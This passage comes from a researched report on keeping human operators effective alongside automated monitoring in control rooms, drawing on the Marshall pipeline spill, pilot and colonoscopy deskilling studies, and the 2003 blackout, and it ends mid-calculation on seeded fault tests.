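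The thousand-pump model from earlier would be poorly suited to phoning a sleeping person on call. At its middle threshold it would wake them at least once in about 76% of ten-hour nights, usually for a false alarm. At the high threshold it would still do so on 43% of nights. Only warnings that need a response before morning should wake anyone. The person woken should have either half an hour to wake up properly before making a difficult decision or a rested colleague to check it.

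Work-hour rules may not count calls to off-duty staff at home. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a nuclear company can exclude from a person's work hours up to a nominal 30 minutes of unscheduled telephone work from home in each break between shifts, and the break still counts as unbroken. Three ten-minute calls at one, three and five in the morning would fit within that allowance. The company should record every call and let the person start later the next day.

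### The rupture at Marshall, Michigan

At 5:58 p.m. on 25 July 2010, an oil pipeline broke at Marshall, Michigan. The Canadian company Enbridge ran it from a control room in Edmonton, two hours behind Michigan, where the same operator also looked after three other lines. According to the NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), the control room learned of the break more than 17 hours later, at 11:17 a.m. Michigan time, when a gas-utility worker telephoned. Three shifts had been on duty by then.

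The pipeline broke during a planned shutdown, when odd pressure readings are common. The operator received several pressure alarms, then a leak alarm from software that compares the oil entering the line with the oil leaving it. The analyst who interpreted leak alarms attributed this one to column separation, a pocket of vapour that forms where pressure is too low and makes the software unreliable. The leak alarm cleared within minutes because the oil had stopped flowing, as happens after any shutdown, but the operator and his colleague took the cleared alarm as a reason to stop worrying. The pressure at Marshall then stayed at zero for ten hours.

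The evening handover was spoken, as Enbridge specified what staff should pass on but did not require a written record. The incoming operator said he heard about the restart planned for the morning and a pumping station closed for an inspection tool, but not about the alarms. His shift lead said he heard about none of these. The closed station gave the operator a reason to expect a difficult start, so he did not question the low pressure.

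He started the line at 4:04 a.m., and leak alarms appeared within eight minutes. Company rules required him to shut down if he could not resolve a suspected column separation within ten minutes. The shift lead used a draft procedure that allowed more time, and the pumps ran for almost an hour. By the end, oil was entering the line at about 396,000 gallons an hour, but the terminal had received only 71,062 gallons since the start. Another shift lead telephoned the on-call supervisor at 6:35. The supervisor accepted the analyst's explanation and approved a second attempt, which lasted 32 minutes. Just before his shift ended, the operator told a colleague at the terminal, "Something about this feels wrong." The two starts pumped about 683,000 gallons into the broken line, 81% of the oil that escaped.

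The morning shift heard that the line had column separation. Its operator questioned the missing volume, checked the previous shifts' data and found the sudden pressure drop from the evening before. He told his shift lead, who had a colleague ask the regional manager about sending someone to walk the line. The manager advised against it, partly because nobody had called to report oil. Residents had been calling the emergency number about the smell since 9:25 the previous evening, but the dispatchers did not contact Enbridge.

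Tiredness may have contributed, but it cannot explain how the error began. The first restart ran from 2:04 to 3:03 a.m. in Edmonton, and the supervisor took his call at 4:35, close to the low point of the body clock. But the analyst first misread the leak alarm at about four in the afternoon, Edmonton time. Most of the staff had been on a regular schedule for at least two days. The NTSB, which had no details of their sleep, blamed poor teamwork, training and procedures. The pipeline fatigue rule already existed, but companies had until August 2011 to write their procedures for it.

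The analysts had also grown used to column separation. One of them described a typical shift as having five calls, three of them due to column separation. Had they checked this line's history, they would have found that staff had linked only three earlier leak alarms to it, none of them near Marshall, where the land is fairly flat.

### A handover procedure

An alarm list shows what is active now, so a new operator at Marshall could not have learned from it that a leak alarm had sounded and cleared. The most important item for the handover was a warning that was no longer there and that nobody had properly explained. This procedure is built around such items:

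1. Before the shift ends, the system prints every active alarm, every shelved alarm with its reason and expiry time, every early warning still without a finding, and every serious warning that cleared by itself without a confirmed cause. It also lists any model or sensor that is switched off or has new settings.
2. For each item, the outgoing operator writes what she saw, what she thinks caused it, and whether anyone has confirmed that. She adds who is dealing with it and by when.
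3. The incoming operator looks at the trends for the open items before she hears the explanation, going back at least to the start of the previous shift.
4. The two go through the list together at the desk. The incoming operator repeats the open items in her own words and asks what else could have caused each one.
5. Both sign the record with the time. Until then, the outgoing operator remains in charge. If the plant is in the middle of an upset, she stays and the new operator helps.
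6. An unexplained serious warning restricts what the next shift may do. Staff may not restart the equipment until someone has ruled out the dangerous cause.

An invented example of a handover entry for Marshall is: "Pressure at Marshall fell to zero at 17:58 during shutdown. A leak alarm came on at 18:03 and cleared when flow stopped. The analyst suspects column separation, but this is not confirmed. Pressure is still zero. Rule out a leak before restart."

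The last step matters most, because noticing the problem was not enough at Marshall. The morning shift's operator had found the pressure drop by 8:46, two and a half hours before the telephone call, but the staff still did not treat the line as broken. It also helps if the control room can send someone to look without asking a manager. The company could have avoided most of the spill if the evening shift had left an entry that blocked the restart, since four-fifths of the oil went into the line after that shift handed over.

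Step 3 uses the same idea as asking for a person's own judgement before showing them the AI's. It adds time to the handover, which might take 20 minutes in total, and operators will be tempted to skip the step in a month with few open items. US nuclear companies, at least, have no legal reason to rush the handover, because they can exclude it from the working hours they count.

The best trial of structured handover comes from medicine. Amy Starmer and colleagues (2014) introduced a standard format, with training, at nine children's hospitals. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%. They compared the periods before and after the change, so other improvements may have contributed. Handover is also harder in a control room, because operators have to pass on signs that may turn out to mean nothing, while doctors mostly know what is wrong with their patients.

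### Software that estimates how tired or busy an operator is

A company could also try to measure an operator's state directly and adjust her work to it. Cameras can follow her eyelids, and sensors can record her heart rate, skin or brain activity. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, cite laboratory results of more than 90% accuracy for workload estimates that combine several such signals. That figure says little about a night shift. Suppose a detector checks an operator every hour, recognises 90% of dangerously drowsy hours and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If she is that drowsy in 2% of hours, the earlier formula for precision gives

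0.9 × 0.02 / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 16%

so five out of six warnings about her would be false, at a rate of more than one a shift.

Body signals are also hard to interpret. Dybvik and colleagues had 30 people, nearly all students, play four-minute games of Tetris at different difficulties while also switching off alarms. Brain activity rose with the difficulty up to a point and then fell, possibly because players gave up. A low reading could therefore mean an operator has too little to do or far too much. Heart and skin measurements barely differed between the easy and hard games, even though players performed very differently in them. Four minutes is also too short to show the boredom of a long night shift.

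Conklin and colleagues propose estimating an operator's workload from what is happening around her rather than from measurements of her body. Their example is a submarine crew member who handles cyber-security alerts among other duties. The software would rate her workload as high when, for instance, the vessel is tracking more than 15 others or has manoeuvred three times in an hour. It would then hold back minor alerts, examine some of them itself, and pass only the most serious to her or to a team on shore. A control room could use the number of open switching orders, telephone calls and storm warnings in the same way.

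This is dangerous because an operator is busiest when things are going wrong, so the software hides the most alerts at those times. Conklin and colleagues propose that the software estimate danger separately from workload and lower the threshold for alerts when danger is high. It would also keep every hidden alert for later review and regularly send the operator a sample of the cases it would normally handle itself. They have not tested the design, and they describe the link between surroundings and the quality of human review as a hypothesis. A company could test that link cheaply by comparing its operators' past response times with the events in the log.

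Fatigue can also be estimated from work schedules, without sensors. Steven Hursh and colleagues (2006) used 30-day work histories of American train crews to estimate how tired they had been before accidents. Accidents caused by human error were about 65% more likely than chance would predict when the crew's estimated effectiveness was lowest. Such estimates don't account for an operator who slept badly because of a sick child, but they can help identify a bad schedule before anyone works it.

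Operators have good reason to object to closer monitoring. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, examines drone systems that take over tasks when their operator appears overloaded. He warns that employers can gradually start using data collected for support to decide on promotion or fitness for the job. Consent offers weak protection in an organisation with a strict hierarchy, and a model trained on typical operators may be inaccurate for someone whose body or mind works differently. Longo reviewed the literature selectively, so his paper does not show how often these problems occur. The EU's AI Act bans employers from using AI to infer emotions from workers' biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons, but the ban does not cover fatigue, which the Act counts as a physical state.

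Surveillance can also defeat its own purpose, because an operator who expects a drowsiness score to end up in her file will hide her tiredness and be less willing to tell a colleague at four in the morning that she needs a break. If a company uses such a system, it should show the score to the operator first, delete it after the shift and agree in writing with staff that nobody will use it to appraise them. Longo adds that the operator should be able to see why the software moved a task away from her. A company with one person on the desk all night should hire a second operator before it buys a detector, because a drowsiness warning is of little use when nobody can relieve the person on duty.

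## Keeping operators able to work without the automation

Even a rested operator who received a full handover may not know how to run the plant when the software fails. This is usually called deskilling, a term that covers three different problems. She may lose hand skills, such as holding a tank at the right level with a manual valve. She may lose diagnostic skills, such as working out from a few odd readings that a sensor has failed and not a pump. Or she may never have learned either, because the software was already in use when the company hired her.

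Bainbridge predicted that unused skills would fade. The evidence for this is strongest for diagnosis, while well-learned manual skills fade less than her argument implies. The research on newcomers comes mostly from classrooms and operating theatres.

### What airline pilots kept and lost

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for about five hours each. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft. They flew on autopilot, by hand with computed steering cues, and by hand with only the basic instruments, which just two of them said they ever practised.

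The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly sound. On arrival, they missed 2% of their altitude targets on autopilot and 10% in each of the two manual conditions, and they almost never left their course. Their worst result was missing 12 of 32 speed targets in one manual condition when they had to break off a landing and climb away. In the other manual condition, they missed only two of 32.

The pilots did much worse when the researchers turned off the navigation computer and had them use radio beacons, which all of them had learned to do but none still practised. They remembered how to work the equipment, and all but one could tune and fly to a beacon, but they lost track of where they were and what came next. Seven misjudged the point where they had to abandon the approach, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise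 without an error.

The researchers also made instruments fail, after secretly disabling the warnings that would have announced it.

| Failure | Noticed something wrong | Checked other instruments | Consequence | Found the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow altimeter | 100% | 69% | 75% left their altitude | 81% |
| Wrong heading | 94% | 63% | 38% left their heading | 56% |
| False airspeed | 100% | 94% | 94% set off the stall warning | 94% |

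Almost all the pilots noticed the problem, but many kept following the faulty instrument. Pilots who said they practised instrument failures in their regular training did no better. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures.

About every two minutes, the researchers asked the pilots what they were thinking about. When the pilots used the autopilot, 20% of their thoughts had nothing to do with the flight, compared with 7% when they flew by hand on basic instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (r = 0.56). With 16 pilots, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about 0.1 to 0.8, so its strength is very uncertain.

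The study had no comparison group of pilots who seldom used automation, and nobody had tested these pilots earlier in their careers. Some of the errors may therefore reflect the difficulty of the task rather than a loss of skill. But in 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer found the same pattern when they retested trained pilots after four months without flying. The pilots could still control the aircraft well, but their memory for procedures and reasoning had declined significantly. Control-room work is mostly procedures and reasoning, so a utility should worry more about operators losing the ability to diagnose faults than about them losing manual skills.

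### Colonoscopy before, during and after AI

The most widely reported evidence on AI itself comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and some clinics use AI software that marks suspicious spots on the live video. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined records from four Polish clinics that introduced such software in late 2021. After that, the date of each colonoscopy determined whether the software was on. The study compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software was introduced with 648 done without AI in the three months after.

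The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell by 6.0 percentage points, from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the difference 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors were experts with an average of 27.6 years' experience. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of skill loss after exposure to medical AI.

There are good reasons to doubt that the whole fall was lost skill:

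- The clinics did almost twice as many procedures in the second period, 1,382 with and without AI, because a national screening programme had stopped and freed capacity. The doctors may have hurried, and the researchers had no record of how long they spent looking.
- With the AI on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is still below the 28.4% they had managed without it. The difference could be chance. But trials usually find that AI raises detection, so the patients or the pace of work may have lowered it for everyone.
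- The two clinics with the highest rates at the start fell most, as they would if their early figures had been partly luck.
- The number of advanced adenomas per examination, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

Three months is also a short time to forget a skill practised for 27 years. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors used to the software become less motivated and less focused without it. That would be a change of habit, which might reverse quickly.

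A Norwegian trial offers some support for this. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before | With AI | After removal |
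|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group changed significantly from the first phase to the last. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). This is evidence against a lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, but a smaller loss is still possible.

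The Norwegian study tested doctors after the AI had been removed, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days, so it did not repeat the Polish study. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once the AI is removed. They also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline, though doctors may have improved enough with practice in that time to hide a loss. A control room whose software occasionally goes down is more like the Polish clinics than the Norwegian ones, because its operators will have to work unaided at short notice while still using the software the rest of the time.

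### Newcomers who start with the software

Even the less experienced Norwegian doctors had each done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, so their results don't show what happens to someone who learns with AI from the first day. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing this in a study of nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students practising mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than those without one, but 17% worse in a later exam that everyone took without a chatbot. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

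Matthew Beane (2019) found that most of the trainees he observed in robotic surgery got little practice, because the robot lets the senior surgeon do nearly everything alone, whereas open surgery requires a trainee's help. Trainee operators could also get too little practice if software drafts every diagnosis and an experienced colleague approves it. No comparable study has settled whether this happens in control rooms, but companies should take the risk seriously because refresher training cannot restore a skill that an operator never learned.

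### The case for letting skills go

Many people think "deskilling" is the wrong word for what automation does to operators. Before automatic controls, grid operators balanced supply and demand by telephoning power stations, and few would want to return to that. Zuboff's mill workers stopped judging pulp by touch but could learn to understand more of the process from data. On this view, an operator who no longer reads gauges has time to learn how to judge a model, oversee several sites and deal with unusual faults. A test of her old tasks would measure only the skills she had lost. Manual practice takes time away from learning the new skills, and on a live plant it can cause the kind of upset it is meant to prepare for. A second, independent monitoring system might be a better backup than a person who practises twice a year.

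The argument holds for skills that the company has replaced for good, but not for those that the emergency plan still requires, such as diagnosing faults from raw trends when the model is down. Some new skills also depend on old ones, since an operator can hardly judge a diagnosis that she couldn't have made. And the pilots' wandering thoughts suggest that the freed time does not always go into something better.

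A manager can identify many of the skills operators need to practise by listing each task the emergency plan gives to a person. For other skills, a rough calculation helps. Suppose five operators each drill for 16 hours a year at $80 an hour, for a total of $6,400 a year. If they have to diagnose a serious fault unaided once in ten years, and a wrong diagnosis costs $1 million, the drills save more than they cost when they cut the chance of a wrong diagnosis by more than 6.4 percentage points.

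### Refresher training in simulated plants

Annette Kluge, Barbara Frank and colleagues ran two experiments, each with 68 participants, on how people forget plant procedures. Participants learned to start up a simulated plant and later had a short refresher. Practising the procedure again and having to demonstrate it both helped them retain the skill, although demonstrating it was more mentally demanding. In the second experiment, mentally rehearsing the steps and answering questions about them both helped people remember the procedure. Neither of these refreshers needs a simulator, so an operator could do one at her desk during a quiet night shift.

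In later experiments with 240 participants, they separated procedures with a fixed order, procedures whose next step depends on the plant, and tasks that run in parallel. Drills should include all three, because practising a pump start from a checklist is poor preparation for situations the checklist doesn't fit. In *Retention of a standard operating procedure under the influence of social stress*, Kluge, Silbert and colleagues (2019) added stress to the retention test, making it a little closer to a real upset, when other people are waiting for the operator to remember the procedure.

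*What should I do now?* describes two field studies in the chemical industry, which has no refresher standard comparable to aviation's. In one, 24 trainee technicians refreshed emergency skills in virtual reality. In the other, 45 people practised teamwork through short games at work. Participants liked both, and the researchers saw potential to counteract skill decay, an encouraging but modest result.

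None of these experiments tested working operators of grids, pipelines, railways, waterworks or nuclear plants before and after they got AI monitoring. The experiments on pilots, doctors and volunteers show which kinds of skill are at risk, but not how fast control room operators would lose them, so each company has to measure this in its own operators.

### A practice plan

The plan begins with the tasks operators would have to do if the software stopped, how soon they would have to do each one, and how often they already do it in normal work. The table lists these for the invented waterworks.

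| Task without the software | Needed within | Normal practice | How to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a tank level by hand | Minutes | Twice a year | On the real plant, monthly |
| Tell a failed sensor from a failed pump | An hour | A few times a year | Simulator, every three months |
| Watch the plant with no alarm list | Minutes | None | Simulator, every three months |
| Spot a worn bearing from trends | Days | Rare, since the model usually warns first | One group of pumps judged by hand each week |
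| Search old outage records | Days | None | Let it go |

For the weekly group of pumps, the operator reads the trends and writes down her judgement without seeing the model's output. A colleague sees the model's warnings and steps in if she misses one. This keeps her in the habit of reading trends, but it won't give her enough faults to practise on. In the earlier example of 1,000 pumps with about 183 faults a year, a group of 100 would have about 18, or fewer than four for each of five operators. Operators have to get the rest of their practice from recorded faults in a simulator.

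Simulator sessions should mix four conditions: monitoring that works, monitoring that operators know is off, monitoring that has stopped without notice, and monitoring that gives a wrong diagnosis. If every session contained a wrong diagnosis, operators would learn to reject advice. The faults should also change each time, because the pilots seem to have gained little from familiar ones. Operators should have to name a second measurement that supports their diagnosis before they act, because failing to cross-check hurt the pilots' performance most.

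Three months between sessions is a starting guess, and the company can correct it with its own results. Suppose operators score 90% straight after a drill and 81% in a surprise test three months later, and the lowest acceptable score is 75%. If the score keeps falling by the same proportion, the longest safe interval is

3 × ln(90 / 75) / ln(90 / 81) ≈ 5.2 months

People often forget fastest at first, so their skills may decline more slowly later. An average also doesn't show when an individual operator drops to 60%, and that operator needs her own practice schedule.

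The retention test has to come at the start of a session, before any refresher practice. It should record whether the operator found the cause, how long she took and which readings she checked. In a small crew, a drop in scores from one year to the next could easily be chance. An example is five operators who face four faults each and solve 18 of 20 one year but 14 of 20 the next (p = 0.24). Two poor years in a row, or several people missing the same kind of fault, would be a better reason to change the training.

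Field rounds maintain operators' knowledge of what the screens don't show. An operator could spend one shift in ten with the field crew. Before leaving the desk, she writes down what she expects to find at each machine, then compares it with what she sees, hears and smells. For a desk with five operators, covering these shifts takes about half of an extra operator's time.

New operators should start without the software's diagnoses. A trainee might diagnose 20 recorded faults from raw trends, with hints from a colleague, and see the software's answer only after committing to her own. She could begin using the software's diagnoses on shift once she passes the same test as the experienced operators.

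### The 2003 blackout

Practice helps only if operators know that the software has failed. On 14 August 2003, operators at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, did not know that theirs had. The blackout that followed left 50 million people without power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. The timeline below comes from the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* and from *August 14, 2003, Blackout* by NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid. MISO was the regional coordinator meant to keep a wider watch over FirstEnergy's area.

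| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:15 | MISO's state estimator gives a bad result. An analyst turns off its automatic five-minute runs to fix it, then forgets to turn them back on and goes to lunch. |
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm program hangs. |
| 14:20–14:54 | Several remote consoles fail, then the main server and its backup. The system pages a computer engineer each time. |
| 14:32 | A neighbouring utility telephones about a line that tripped and reconnected. FirstEnergy has no alarm or record of it. |
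| 15:05 | The first of three major lines touches a tree and trips. No alarm sounds. |
| About 15:08 | Support staff have restarted the servers but do not test the alarms, which are still dead. |
| 16:04 | MISO's tools are fully working again. |
| 16:06 | Another line trips, and failures spread beyond Ohio. |

More than 90 minutes passed before FirstEnergy's operators began to suspect that the alarm program had failed. For most of that time the measurements were still arriving, and the right display would have shown the lost line, but the operators had no reason to look for one. They even dismissed phone warnings from other companies because of their outdated picture of the grid.

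The computer staff knew that the servers had failed but not that the alarms had, and they had no procedure for telling the operators about either. NERC concluded that removing any one of the causes it identified could have stopped the sequence of events. It may have been too confident about the alarms. Even if the operators had known the alarms weren't working, they would have had to page through many displays by hand, without an overview of the whole grid, and FirstEnergy did not routinely calculate what the next failure would do. They would still have had a chance, because all three lines stayed in service for 51 minutes after the alarms stopped.

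### Noticing that the monitoring has stopped

A silent failure is one that looks the same as a quiet plant. Silence is itself a clue if alarms are normally frequent. With an average of λ alarms an hour arriving independently, the chance of none in t hours is

e^(−λt)

At the target rate of about six alarms an hour, the chance of an hour without any is 0.25%, and the chance of 90 minutes without any is about 0.01%. Real alarms come in bursts, so long gaps are more common than this, but a clock showing the time since the last alarm would still be worth having. It would be no use for early warnings, because the thousand-pump model gives 3.4 a day at its middle threshold, so about one day in 30 would have none even with the system working.

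A heartbeat is a signal a program sends at regular intervals to show it is running. A separate program, often called a watchdog, raises the alarm when the signal stops. NERC's *TOP-010-1(i)*, a standard for the companies that run the grid, requires a monitor that notifies operators when the alarm processor fails, and NERC's *IRO-018-1(i)* requires the same of regional coordinators. A company should check which versions are in force. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) adds that a stalled alarm processor must not be able to disable the monitor.

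The alarm program should send the heartbeat itself, and only after it has finished processing a batch of data. FirstEnergy's alarm program was stuck in an endless loop while its server was still running, so a heartbeat from the server would have continued for 27 minutes after the alarms stopped.

Known test inputs go further by checking whether the system still gives the right answer. The company can send a false over-limit measurement through the whole chain every ten minutes and confirm that it triggers an alarm. To test an early-warning model, it can replay data from a past fault each day under the name of a pump that doesn't exist. The model should give the same warning every time.

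| Silent failure | Heartbeat from the program | Test alarm | Replayed fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm program hangs | Detects it | Detects it | Misses it |
| Someone leaves the model switched off | Detects it | Misses it | Detects it |
| An update spoils the model | Misses it | Misses it | Usually detects it |
| One sensor freezes at a normal value | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

The frozen sensor needs a different check, such as a rule that flags any reading that hasn't changed for an hour, or a comparison with a second instrument. Replaying one fault shows only that the model can still detect that fault, so the company should rotate through several faults.

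A test alarm every ten minutes would have revealed FirstEnergy's failure by about 14:24, some 40 minutes before the first line tripped. But it would also add 144 alarms a day, as many as an operator should receive in total. A small program should therefore receive the tests, while the operator sees only a line such as "Alarms last tested 14:10". If a test fails, the program should alert the operator by a separate route, such as a light and buzzer on the desk, rather than only paging the computer staff.

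Some checks should follow particular events. After any restart, staff should run the test before telling the operators that the system is back. An automatic run that someone turns off for repair should turn back on after an hour unless that person extends the time. When a caller describes something that the screen doesn't show, the operator should test the alarms before deciding that the caller is wrong.

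### Reverting to alarms and manual rounds

The company should write down in advance when to stop relying on the software. Otherwise an operator has to argue for doing so while dealing with an unusual situation. These criteria are invented, and each site would need its own figures.

| Failure | When to revert | What the shift does |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm program | Two missed tests in a row | One operator does nothing but scan a fixed list of displays. Another calls neighbouring companies and the field crew. |
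| Early-warning model | A missed replay, or data more than an hour old | The shift relies on fixed-limit alarms and starts manual readings within a day. |
| Sensors at one site | Readings frozen for 15 minutes | Someone goes to the site. |

How soon operators must start manual readings after the model goes down depends on how long a replacement part takes to arrive. In the earlier example of a slowly warming bearing, the low threshold gave 15.3 days' notice and the replacement took 14 days to arrive. That left 1.3 days to spare, so the company could lose a pump if the model were down for a weekend. If the part arrived in a week, the shift could wait several days before resuming its rounds.

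Any operator should be able to revert to manual rounds without asking a manager, since a needless day of them does little harm. Going back to the software should be harder, requiring a passed test, a second person's agreement and a review of the data from the period when nobody was monitoring it.

Reverting to manual rounds also takes people, who may have been let go because of the automation. At the single waterworks, restoring three rounds a shift brings the operator's workload from 80 minutes to 120, which she can manage. A regional operator with ten such sites can't manage the increase with its existing staff, because two extra rounds at each site come to 20 rounds of 40 minutes, or more than 13 hours of walking in every 12-hour shift. With half an hour's driving for each round, the total is over 23 hours. If one person can do eight hours of this in a shift, the company needs three more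 people by day and three by night. It should know who they are and whether they have walked those rounds in the past year.

Scanning displays by hand is just as demanding. If there are 60 displays and each takes 20 seconds to check, one sweep lasts 20 minutes, and a new problem goes unseen for ten minutes on average. A second person would halve that delay. A single overview screen that doesn't depend on the alarm program would help more, but FirstEnergy's operators didn't have one.

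Once a year, on a quiet day, the company should have operators work a whole shift without the software, which keeps running but is visible only to a supervisor. The first attempt will probably reveal practical problems that simulators don't include, such as a gauge nobody can read, a missing key, or an inspection round that only a retired colleague knew how to walk.

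## Testing whether human oversight works, and what the rules require

A day without the software shows whether operators can manage alone, but not whether they and the software do better together than separately. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two did alone, and the losses were mostly in tasks that involved making decisions. Few of the experiments resembled a control room, but the result is a good reason to test the operator and the software as one system.

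Suppose a model warns of a share s of all faults. The operator acts on a share c of those warnings and finds a share r of the remaining faults by herself. Together they catch

s × c + (1 − s) × r

At its middle threshold, the invented pump model warns of 80.5% of faults. If operators act on 90% of the true warnings and find 10% of the faults the model misses, operators and model together catch 74% of faults. If operators act on only 60% of the true warnings, the total falls to 50%. The supplier's figure of 80.5% is correct in both cases. If operators caught 65% of faults on their rounds before the software was introduced, it would increase the share of faults caught in the first case and reduce it in the second.

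### A silent run, a baseline and a staged start

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise companies to first try software on test equipment, where crude simulations let engineers make changes quickly. They recommend then moving it to more realistic systems with real hardware attached, and using it in the live plant only after it has performed well enough on those systems.

For its first months on the live plant, the software should receive live data and record its warnings without showing them to the operators, who work as before. During these months, the company records a baseline of which faults the operators found, how long each took to find, how they responded to existing alarms and how busy they were in the worst hour. The company can't reconstruct these figures once the operators have seen the software.

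The silent run has to last longer when faults are rarer. With 1,000 pumps, the company will have a good estimate of the false-positive rate within weeks, but three months would produce only about 46 faults. If the model warned of 37 of them, its sensitivity would be about 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 66% to 91%. Engineers should also inspect a random sample of pumps that neither the model nor the operators flagged. Otherwise, faults that both missed may go uncounted, and both will look better than they are.

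The silent model may also detect a dangerous fault that nobody else has noticed, so an engineer who isn't on shift should see its most serious warnings and be required to pass them on. The company can record each warning passed on this way as a fault the operators had not found by that time.

A company should introduce the software at some desks later than at others. With ten desks, it could add two a month in random order, so that the desks still waiting serve as a comparison group. In an invented example, the average time from the first sign of a fault to a response falls from 40 minutes to 28 at desks with the software, and from 40 to 34 at desks without it. The software then accounts for about six of the twelve minutes saved, and the rest may come from mild weather or new sensors. The before-and-after figures on track inspection and colonoscopy were hard to interpret because they lacked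 a comparison group.

Introducing the software to desks in random order matters because the keenest crews would otherwise volunteer to go first. With only ten desks, chance could still produce a difference of several minutes, and operators who swap desks take their new habits with them. A waterworks with a single desk could alternate weeks with and without the software, but habits would carry over between weeks.

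### Measuring workload in a working control room

A company also has to choose how to measure workload during these stages. *Investigating Cognitive Load in Energy Network Control Rooms* (Afzal, Prouzeau and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the few studies in a working control room. The researchers followed three operators for four days in Brisbane, where the Australian Energy Market Operator runs the grid for Queensland, Victoria and Tasmania. Each operator works at seven screens. The three had less than a year, 15 years and nearly 30 years of experience. The researchers recorded two days of simulated emergencies and two uneventful days of real work.

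After each session, the operators rated from 0 to 100 how much attention the work had demanded on each of eight scales, such as visual processing and speech. The researchers averaged the eight ratings into one score. They also recorded the operators' heartbeats with electrodes on the wrists, and one operator per session wore eye-tracking glasses. The table shows how two operators' scores changed during the simulations.

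| Event | Operator with under a year's experience | Operator with 15 years' experience |
|---|---|---|
| A line has to go out of service at short notice | 7 to 84 | 28 to 55 |
| The operators discover a cyber attack | 71 to 15 | 59 to 81 |
| Fire breaks out near a main line | 10 to 53 | 31 to 80 |
| The line fails | 10 to 90 | 80 to 100 |

The cyber attack shows why a company should look at each operator separately. The experienced operator took over the response and the newer one probably had little to do, but the average of their scores fell from 65 to 48, which could be misread as the work becoming easier. In the second half of the fire exercise, the experienced operator gave the maximum score throughout and wrote that there was too much work to do all the required tasks, which is more useful for a manager to know than any average.

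The heart signals sometimes did not match the workload ratings. When the fire broke out, the experienced operator's rating more than doubled, but the heart signal suggested less stress. Later, the newer operator's rating fell to 10 while they seemed mostly to be watching, but the heart signal suggested more stress. Afzal and colleagues suggest that experience calmed the first operator and the tense atmosphere affected the newer one.

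It is also somewhat unclear what the heart signal measured. The researchers describe it as the variation in the time between successive heartbeats, which is normally a few hundredths of a second. But their values run from about 0.6 to 0.9, which looks more like the average time between beats in seconds. A company that wants to use heart signals should have a specialist check them, and not rely on them when they contradict what the operator reports.

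The eye tracking was more useful because it revealed problems that the utility could fix. During the fire exercise, the experienced operator spent about 40% of one phase looking at a procedure on one screen, while repeatedly glancing at the other screens where the actions had to be carried out. The procedures were separate documents that operators had to find by hand among hundreds of others. In normal work, the operator with 30 years' experience looked at one screen about half the time. The gaze data showed that the layout suited this work but made emergencies harder to handle. A company that adds an AI display should check whether it gives operators another distant place to look.

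Scores also varied with the day. At the morning handover after several days off, the newest operator gave a score of 90, then gave 50 the next morning. The most experienced operator gave 83 and 84. A baseline from one or two shifts would therefore be unreliable, and the company should include the first shift after a break.

Afzal and colleagues did not time individual tasks, although timing is the easiest way to find out whether the work fits into the shift. Suppose telephone calls take 20 minutes of an operator's busiest hour, outage approvals 18 and alarms 10. She is busy for 48 minutes, or 80% of the hour, which is the usual upper limit. An early warning that takes 15 minutes to check raises the total to 63 minutes, so something has to wait. Telephone records and control-system logs already contain most of these times, but they don't include time spent thinking, so an operator who seems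 idle may be working out what an odd reading means.

The Brisbane study involved only three people and no AI, and the researchers did not score how well the operators handled the emergencies. It therefore can't show how much workload is too much. A company has to measure performance separately, using faults with known answers.

### Planting faults and wrong advice

Real faults happen too rarely to test operators quickly, so the company has to run seeded tests. An engineer inserts recorded or simulated faults into normal data and counts how many the operators and the software catch together.

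Suppose they catch 18 out of 20 faults, or 90%. As in the supplier's test of the pump model, the 95% confidence interval is about 68% to 99%. If the true rate were 68%, they would catch 18 or more only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 99%, they would catch 18 or fewer about as rarely. A test with 20 faults can therefore reveal a very bad arrangement, but it can't distinguish a good one from a mediocre one.

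A company that needs evidence of at least 90% detection can ask how likely a perfect score would be if the true rate were exactly 90%. The chance of catching n faults in a row is then

0.9ⁿ

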